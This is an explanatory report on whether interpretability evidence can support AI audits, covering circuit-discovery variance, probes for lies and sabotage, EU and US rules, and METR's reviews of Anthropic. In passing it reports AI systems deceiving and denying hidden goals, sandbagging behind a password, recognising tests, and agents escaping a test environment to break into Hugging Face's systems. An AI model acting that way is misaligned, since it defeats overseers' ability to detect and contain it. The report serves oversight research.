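Part of the problem is the shortcut used to estimate each edge's effect, and a better shortcut helps. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a scoring method whose circuits overlap at least as much as the standard method's, and often more. But better estimates can't remove all the variation, because an edge's importance still varied a lot from prompt to prompt when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly for one small model.

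### One task and 7,561 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what happens when two competent analysts study the same model with the same tool but choose different, defensible settings. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 156 components and 32,491 edges, and the task about who receives the ball. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the plan and the pass marks before running it.

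The plan covered seven kinds of choice, including the scoring method, the replacement activations, the measure of success and the cutoff for keeping an edge. The options all came from published software and made 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed whenever Mahale ran it, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the cutoff, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

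A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed (spread over many components). Mahale's main result is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

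F = 1 − [Σ n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and Σ is the sum over all the statements. Suppose five analysts study a model, and three conclude "early layers" and two "late layers". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and N(N − 1) is 5 × 4 = 20, so F is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because six of the ten pairs of analysts disagree.

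In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The analyses produced nine different statements, so the rate could not have been much higher than 89%. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts it. Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, or 90% or 95% under a stricter rule, but no statement came close to even 80%.

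| What Mahale held fixed | Share of pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The method of replacing activations | 70.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The number of edges in the circuit | 27.5% |

Of the seven choices, the measure of success had the most influence, but most pairs of analyses still disagreed after it was standardised. The number of edges, which results from the seven choices and ranged from 10 to 10,000, mattered far more. All 2,067 analyses that kept 10,000 edges reached the same conclusion. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because only the two most common conclusions came from that many analyses, and a circuit of 10,000 edges is too large to count as sparse. At least 66% of the analyses behind this conclusion, the most common one, therefore used circuits containing almost a third of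 the model, which explain very little. Much of the contradiction between "early" and "late" may come from comparing huge circuits with tiny ones.

Two auditors who agreed on a circuit size in advance would disagree less often, but the average flip rate of 27.5% probably understates how often they would still disagree. That average includes the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which never conflicted with others of the same size. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

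Mahale also drew random circuits with the same numbers of edges as the real ones. The random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs, more often than the real circuits, so the real circuits carry some information about the model. This difference appears only up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits touch nearly every component, so they nearly always produce the same uninformative statement.

The study covers one small model, one task and one software library, whose scoring methods are closely related. As of August, Mahale had planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so. The analyses that dropped out were also unevenly spread, as one measure of success lost almost none of its analyses and another lost 78%.

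The study also gives every combination of settings equal weight, while two auditors following the same manual would share most of their settings. DNA analysts had a similar problem in the proficiency test where they used different programs and hypotheses. Mahale's result is therefore a good reason not to accept a circuit from a single analysis, but it is a poor estimate of how often auditors with a detailed protocol would disagree.

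### Whether a behaviour has only one explanation

When two analysts find different circuits, one of them may be wrong, or the model may have more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for the second possibility on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

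A toy network may have much more spare capacity than a language model. When the same researchers trained networks on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell but stayed large.

Language models show a milder version of the problem. The AI company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried similar questions on three smaller models, choosing 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets. Changing all 12 flipped the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone. An auditor who found one such subset could truthfully report that it affects the answer, but not that it is the only one that does.

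Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on one another's words. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

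This doesn't seem to be true of Mahale's circuits. If it were, the disagreements would matter less. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right, and the two circuits agreed on about 60% of them, hardly more than chance given their accuracy. The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

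The circuit a model uses can also depend on wording. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate circuits for two groups of sentence patterns that tested the same point of grammar. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a request in countless ways.

Several circuits can sometimes explain the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer says that switching off a circuit stops a behaviour, an auditor can test that directly, even if other circuits would also work. But if a bank says that its model doesn't use an applicant's sex, finding one circuit that ignores sex proves little. The auditor would have to rule out every other way that sex could affect the model's output.

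### Control tests with random networks

DNA laboratories run blank samples alongside real ones, because a profile from a blank reveals contamination. The equivalent check for an interpretability tool is to run it on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and used standard statistics to find brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

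Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on sparse autoencoders, the tools that split activations into features. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations of these randomized models, and had an AI model describe each feature in words. The descriptions often predicted where a feature would be active about as well as they did for trained models. However, features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. The results are therefore stronger evidence against scores based on these predictions than against sparse autoencoders.

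In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well at making targeted changes to the model's answers.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of the features autoencoders recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the feature behind a hidden fault may well be rare.

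Sparse autoencoder features are also hard to reproduce. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and in one case just 30% of the features reappeared. More reassuringly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that do reappear carry most of the useful signal.

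A control has to match the claim it tests. In another experiment, Yavuz switched off 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The 12 neurons probably carried no information about any particular city, because giving them the values they had on other capital questions barely changed the answer. Many researchers would have stopped after the random control and concluded that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

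### Detecting a property without explaining it

Researchers can measure a tool's error rate even if nobody understands how it works. But an account of a model's mechanism, like a likelihood ratio, can't be checked against an independent measurement. A probe is more like a breath tester. It only detects whether a property such as lying is present, so researchers can test it on labelled examples and count its mistakes.

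Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on about 150,000 conversations labelled for whether the model had knowingly said something false. They then tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so nobody could identify the lies from the words alone. On the model where detection worked best, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest denials.

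The results were weaker elsewhere. For five of the eight models, a probe scored a random lie above a random honest denial at least 90% of the time, but for one model the figure was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried a simpler check, which did about as well overall. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This check requires access to the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

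Probes had a clearer advantage at spotting sabotage by AI agents. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than another AI model that read the agent's actions. The researchers chose the threshold for flagging a step using the test data, so the rates on new data could be worse.

Low error rates can also mislead when lies are rare. Suppose that one denial in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe with the 94% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate checks a million denials. It will flag 940 of the 1,000 lies and 19,980 honest denials, so only about one flag in 22 will be correct. Treating a flag as near-certain proof would repeat the prosecutor's fallacy.

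Measuring the error rate requires correct labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Hollinsworth and colleagues encountered this problem with a model they had trained to promote a cloud company only to business customers. When the model denied this goal to a free user, the probe almost never flagged the denial. The probe may have failed, or the model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that setting.

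### Detectors on new data

A probe's error rate, like a DNA program's, applies only to data similar to the test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with hacking. A simple probe missed 14% of short requests and 99% of requests in very long prompts. A design that looks for the strongest signal in any short stretch of text missed only 3% of the requests in very long prompts, but it missed 42% of requests that another AI model had disguised as stories. Google used what it learned to put probes into its public Gemini products.

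Sparse autoencoder features don't reliably solve this problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports that the best features for judging whether a model could answer a question were about 80% accurate on familiar data, compared with 90% for ordinary probes. The accuracy of both varied widely on new data.

One cause is that a probe may learn the style of its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had an AI model select the parts of the activations that seemed related to deception in general, and trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained directly on the new data in one test, but only 25% in another. Another problem, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), is that some probes that developers present as deception detectors actually detect lies, so they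 could miss a model that deceives people using only true statements.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes reading a fixed prompt keep working after small technical changes to how the model runs, either at a different numerical precision or with more requests processed at once.

Updating the model is riskier. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose to 15%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the change. Where Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to about 1% without any new labels.

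## What regulators and auditors can now demand

No published rule now in force requires developers to produce interpretability evidence before releasing an AI model, so a developer that uses probes, and resets them after each update, does so by choice. Several rules require tests and documents, and a few let a regulator examine the model itself, usually as a last resort.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but kept the original dates for general-purpose models.

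| Provision | What it requires or allows | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2 | Developers of high-risk systems document the system's general logic, its test results, and measures that help users interpret its outputs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 74(12) | Regulators can see the documentation and the training, validation and testing data | In practice, the same dates |
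| Article 74(13) | Regulators can see the source code if other checks fall short | In practice, the same dates |
| Article 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can get an explanation from the organisation that used the system | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Article 92 | The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 74(12), 74(13) and 86 concern only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the high-risk duties begin.

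Annex IV comes closest to requiring interpretability. It calls for a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", which someone who wrote a program's rules by hand can give directly. The developer of a trained model could describe its architecture, training data and training goal without explaining what the weights ended up doing. Mahale, who quotes this requirement, found that circuit findings change too easily with the analyst's settings to be used in such documents. The Annex also calls for a description of the technical measures users need in order to interpret the system's outputs, but a confidence score or a good manual might be enough.

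Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. An organisation can produce this explanation without looking inside the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a record of the system's inputs and outputs. The method estimates how much each feature of an input helps to predict the decision, then lists the most useful features. The paper tests it on a résumé filter that ran on an OpenAI model, without access to the model's weights. The method highlighted the words that best predicted whether an applicant would pass.

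A feature can predict a decision without causing it. Suppose a filter rejects applicants who lack a degree, and most of those applicants live in one district. The district would help predict rejections even if the filter ignored addresses. An applicant could therefore receive a clear explanation that wrongly gives the district as the reason.

Article 74(13) sets a stricter test for access to source code than the New Jersey court applied to Pickett. A regulator can get the code only if it needs it to judge whether the system complies, and only after it has exhausted tests and document checks or shown that they are insufficient. Source code is also the wrong thing to examine when the system is a trained model. Annex VII suits trained models better because it lets a notified body (an outside organisation that certifies products) ask for the model and its parameters, again as a last resort. But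 developers certify most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, so a notified body would rarely be involved.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act matters most for frontier models. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle it, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, but the other technical means could plausibly include them.

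Article 92 lets the Commission investigate models, but the Commission does not approve them before release. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to test them adversarially, which means trying to provoke failures. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

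Under the Code, the developer assesses a model's risks before release, decides whether they are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report. The Code asks for state-of-the-art evaluations, and most of its examples are behavioural, such as benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also says the evaluation team should have whatever access to the model the work requires. A developer could meet these commitments with or without interpretability.

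Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and the developer judges who is qualified.

### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and the law gives the state no right to examine the model.

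SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines them narrowly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger a mandatory report. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

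New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law requires interpretability findings.

The federal government has a voluntary framework for examining models before release. It stems from a June 2026 executive order that called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House in September to publish the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The public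 therefore can't tell whether the government runs only behavioural tests or also asks for internal evidence.

Although the framework is voluntary, the government has other ways to stop a release. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary tests.

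The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It would go further than either state law by requiring audits of frontier developers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Anthropic drafted its own version, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than no law, because it would override so many state rules. Whether mandatory audits would produce interpretability evidence depends on what the auditors must examine and what access they get.

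### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some developers already invite outside review without being legally required to. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Three of the claims were that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

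METR examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers, who call their review relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

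METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

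These conclusions are consistent, because a misaligned model is still fairly safe if it can't do much. Behavioural tests are also better evidence of what a model can do than of whether it is misaligned, so METR agreed with Anthropic on the part of the argument that such tests support best. That part will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then need better evidence about whether its models are misaligned.

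There is no agreed way to supply that evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants developers to publish their evidence so that others can help develop standards. A law that required an audit now would leave the auditor to decide how much evidence is enough.

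METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, when it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic revised both reports, and METR reviewed the revisions. The reviews thus improved the written argument.

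None of this is a check before release. The August report covered models that Anthropic had in July, and METR published its review on 20 October. A DNA laboratory that worked this way would use a program in casework for three months before learning whether outsiders accepted its validation study.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Access*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis.

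METR next assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much access an audit needs

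Developers resist giving auditors access because it could expose trade secrets, so it helps to know which kinds of access improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using a small neural network trained for each task as the auditor. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's output. At higher levels it also received the probabilities behind the output, and then the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

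The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

Extra internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use them. The outputs already contain everything that defines the gap, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

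A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, so the gap is 0.15. If an auditor checks n applicants from each group, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the true gap, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.45 × 0.55/n)

With 50 applicants per group, this is about 0.10, or two-thirds of the gap. With 5,000, it is about 0.01. That improvement doesn't require access to the model's activations.

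The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. With full access, the chance that it ranked a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 50% to about 69%, averaged over the different budgets. The layer nearest the input helped because it still carried traces of what the model had actually received. However, the simulated developer did not fake activations. One that did might be harder to catch, although faking many consistent layers is more difficult than changing one answer.

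Both of these tasks used small classifiers. For the third, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the auditor had | Average chance of ranking a random lie above a random honest reply |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 90% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 92% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 98% |

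Nearly all the benefit came from access to the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added a percentage point or less. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could offer most of the useful access through its own servers without sharing the weights. Full access added 21 points for Mistral's model but only 8 for Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model might not suit another.

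The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With the most data and full access, its average fell from 99% to 67%. When Llama lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the auditor did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made it slightly worse at detecting new lies, probably because it had learned details of the training lies. Those lies came from models instructed to deceive, so the auditor may have partly detected the instruction.

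Goyal and colleagues conclude that a rule should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. Their results support this for fairness audits, where a legal fight for access to activations would be mostly wasted effort. The results also suggest that internal access matters more when the developer or the model may be hiding something, but access alone won't give an auditor a reliable way to detect lies.

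### The dispute over what auditors may publish

An auditor with good access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. After the Hugging Face break-in, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Adams had objected to a similar limit on his review of TrueAllele.

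In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in talks with evaluators, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

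Radar Digital's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving the reports of new evaluators. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

The companies' worry is more reasonable than Cybergenetics' was, because a rival AI developer could use a better training method immediately, without building up a record in court. But a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a new training method makes a model more capable, an auditor may need to describe the method to explain why the risk has grown.

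In November, METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

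That is more than Adams's protective order let him say about STRmix's code. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NIST's reviewers had declined to look at private validation data because readers would have had to trust them in the same way. In court, a judge decides which secrets to protect, but in METR's assessments the company under review decided what to redact.

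Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. According to Rubio-Licht, the idea came from a July essay by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and is based on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could set common terms for access and publication, but its members would be the companies it tests.

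A government examiner would not depend on the developers, but it might face political pressure. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

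## Arguments for and against requiring interpretability evidence

Interpretability evidence is expensive and often unreliable, so examiners have little reason to require it before an AI model is released if tests are enough. Tests can justify trust on their own if four conditions hold.

| Condition | DNA software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the conditions of use | Often, if the laboratory limits the samples it accepts | No |
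| The tested version is the one in use | Only if someone checks | Only in part |
| The system doesn't react to being tested | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No |
| Independent people can check the results | In part | Rarely before release, and on the developer's terms |

### When tests are enough

Nobody can test even a simple program on every input. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) points out that no amount of testing shows for certain what a program will do in an untested situation. The paper also describes a partial solution, which is to establish from the code that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, so that one test can stand for the class. FST's hidden function, for example, dropped a locus when the frequencies of its alleles added up to 0.97 or more. A reviewer who had read that line would know to test mixtures with totals just below and just above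 0.97, which a reviewer without the code would have no reason to try.

The best reason to look inside any system is probably that a finding about how it works can extend a test result to inputs that nobody tested. For an AI model, the finding would have to be something like "the model handles every request to delete files in the same way". Researchers are a long way from establishing anything so general, given that GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate circuits for two sets of sentences testing the same point of grammar.

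It is easier to check that the version in use is the one that was tested. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number. But the fingerprint wouldn't cover the filters, standing instructions and tools that are also part of an AI product. Ordinary software has the same weakness. Kroll and colleagues warn that one line of code can do radically different things depending on the version of another program it relies on.

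Frontier models recognise when they are being tested, which no known DNA program is designed to do. The case for internal evidence is strongest here, because more tests of the same kind won't show whether a model behaves differently outside them. Measurements in real use can show this, as they did with Volkswagen's cars, but they come too late to inform the initial decision to release a model.

Requiring interpretability evidence could make independent checking harder. Once a company releases a chatbot, anyone can repeat a behavioural test on it, whereas most defendants couldn't do this with TrueAllele. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep private. Without that access, an outsider can't rerun a probe to check a company's results.

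Frontier AI therefore does worse than DNA software on most of the conditions. This shows that tests are not enough, but not that interpretability can provide what they lack.

### Reading code and reading weights

The comparison with forensic software is weakest when it comes to inspecting how a system works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Amodei contrasts a video game, where a character says a line because a programmer put it there, with generative AI, whose answers no programmer put there. A program's source code produces its behaviour and also describes it exactly, but a model's weights produce behaviour without describing it in a form that people can read. Kroll and colleagues noted that the source code of a machine-learning system shows how it learned but not the rule it learned from its data.

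Reviewers can also see in code where a program's behaviour changes. To make a program respond to a password, a programmer has to write an instruction that compares the input with the password, and a reviewer can check every such comparison. Cedar, the model that the UK AI Security Institute's red team trained to sandbag, also responded to a password, but its weights contain no such instruction for a reviewer to find.

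Programmers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry uses such proofs and that researchers have verified entire operating systems. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property. For DNA software, the published formulas come close to such a statement, but it is hard to imagine an equally exact one for "doesn't deceive its users".

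Reviewers can miss serious flaws in code even when they can read all of it. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error, exposed much of the internet to attack. It passed an open-source review and went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it. Programmers even hold contests to write malicious code that looks innocent to other programmers.

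Kroll and colleagues use such cases to argue that disclosing source code is often not sufficient to hold a computer system accountable. Even someone who understands the code perfectly can't tell from it whether an agency ran that code in a particular case. Disclosure isn't always necessary either. An agency can commit to a program in advance by publishing a sealed digital record of it, then prove that each result came from that program without revealing how it works. If New York's laboratory had done this with the version of FST that the state commission approved, it could not have added a function unnoticed.

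But developers have to build these methods in from the start. TrueAllele's developer hadn't, so Pickett's lawyers were right to ask for the code. The methods also prove only that a program is consistent, and a program can consistently apply a bad formula. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and they consider testing more powerful when the tester can see a program's internal structure. Two of them were principals at Upturn, which later questioned the testing of TrueAllele in Pickett's case. Their argument is a reason not to treat disclosure as proof, but it does little to justify companies' refusing access.

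### One verdict and many future uses

A criminal court usually has a single result to judge. In *Anderson*, the agreement of five other programs was good evidence about that result, whatever faults TrueAllele might have in other cases. A regulator deciding whether an AI system can be released can't check the results that concern it in this way, because the uses it is worried about haven't happened yet.

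Judge Bove had reason to dismiss an average error rate for software when judging Anderson's result, but a regulator would have reason to care about it. A fault that spoils one run in a million almost certainly didn't affect a given defendant, but over a billion runs it would cause about 1,000 failures.

On the other hand, a regulator, unlike a trial court, can approve a model for a few uses, watch what happens, and then widen or withdraw the approval. A wrong conviction may stand for years before anyone notices. So a regulator can reasonably accept weaker evidence at first, provided early failures would be small and visible. But if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, the regulator needs better evidence than a court does.

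A defendant also has a right and a strong motive to challenge the software. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, bases the right on due process. He says that the government owes people "meaningful notice and an opportunity to be heard" before it takes their liberty or property, and that a black-box system gives no notice (Duke Law, 2026). Nobody has an equivalent right before a company releases a model, and the people the model will harm don't yet know that it will harm them.

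The lack of an opponent is a good argument for putting a requirement into law, because otherwise there may be nobody to demand the evidence. But it also makes the evidence less trustworthy. Mahale's 7,561 defensible analyses of one small model produced nine different conclusions, and a developer with no opponent could pick whichever one made its model look safest. A requirement that let developers evaluate their own models might produce little more than reassuring documents.

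### Glass boxes in criminal justice

Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist also at Duke, argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that the government should have to justify using any AI in a criminal case if lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand it. They call a model interpretable, or a glass box, if a person can see which facts it used and how it combined them.

One example is a checklist from New Mexico for scoring the risk that someone under arrest will commit another crime. It gives 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for a pending charge and 1 for an earlier misdemeanour conviction, with a few other items and a maximum of 13. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction scores 6. If the court has the wrong birth date and the defendant is really 23, a lawyer can quickly show that the score should be 4, whereas nobody might notice the error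 if the formula were secret.

Garrett and Rudin argue that for data in tables, such as ages and criminal records, simple models are usually no less accurate than complex ones, though many judges and scholars have assumed otherwise. They cite a one-sentence rule, using only age, sex and number of previous crimes, that predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program said to use up to 137 inputs. This may be because rearrest depends heavily on chance, so many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

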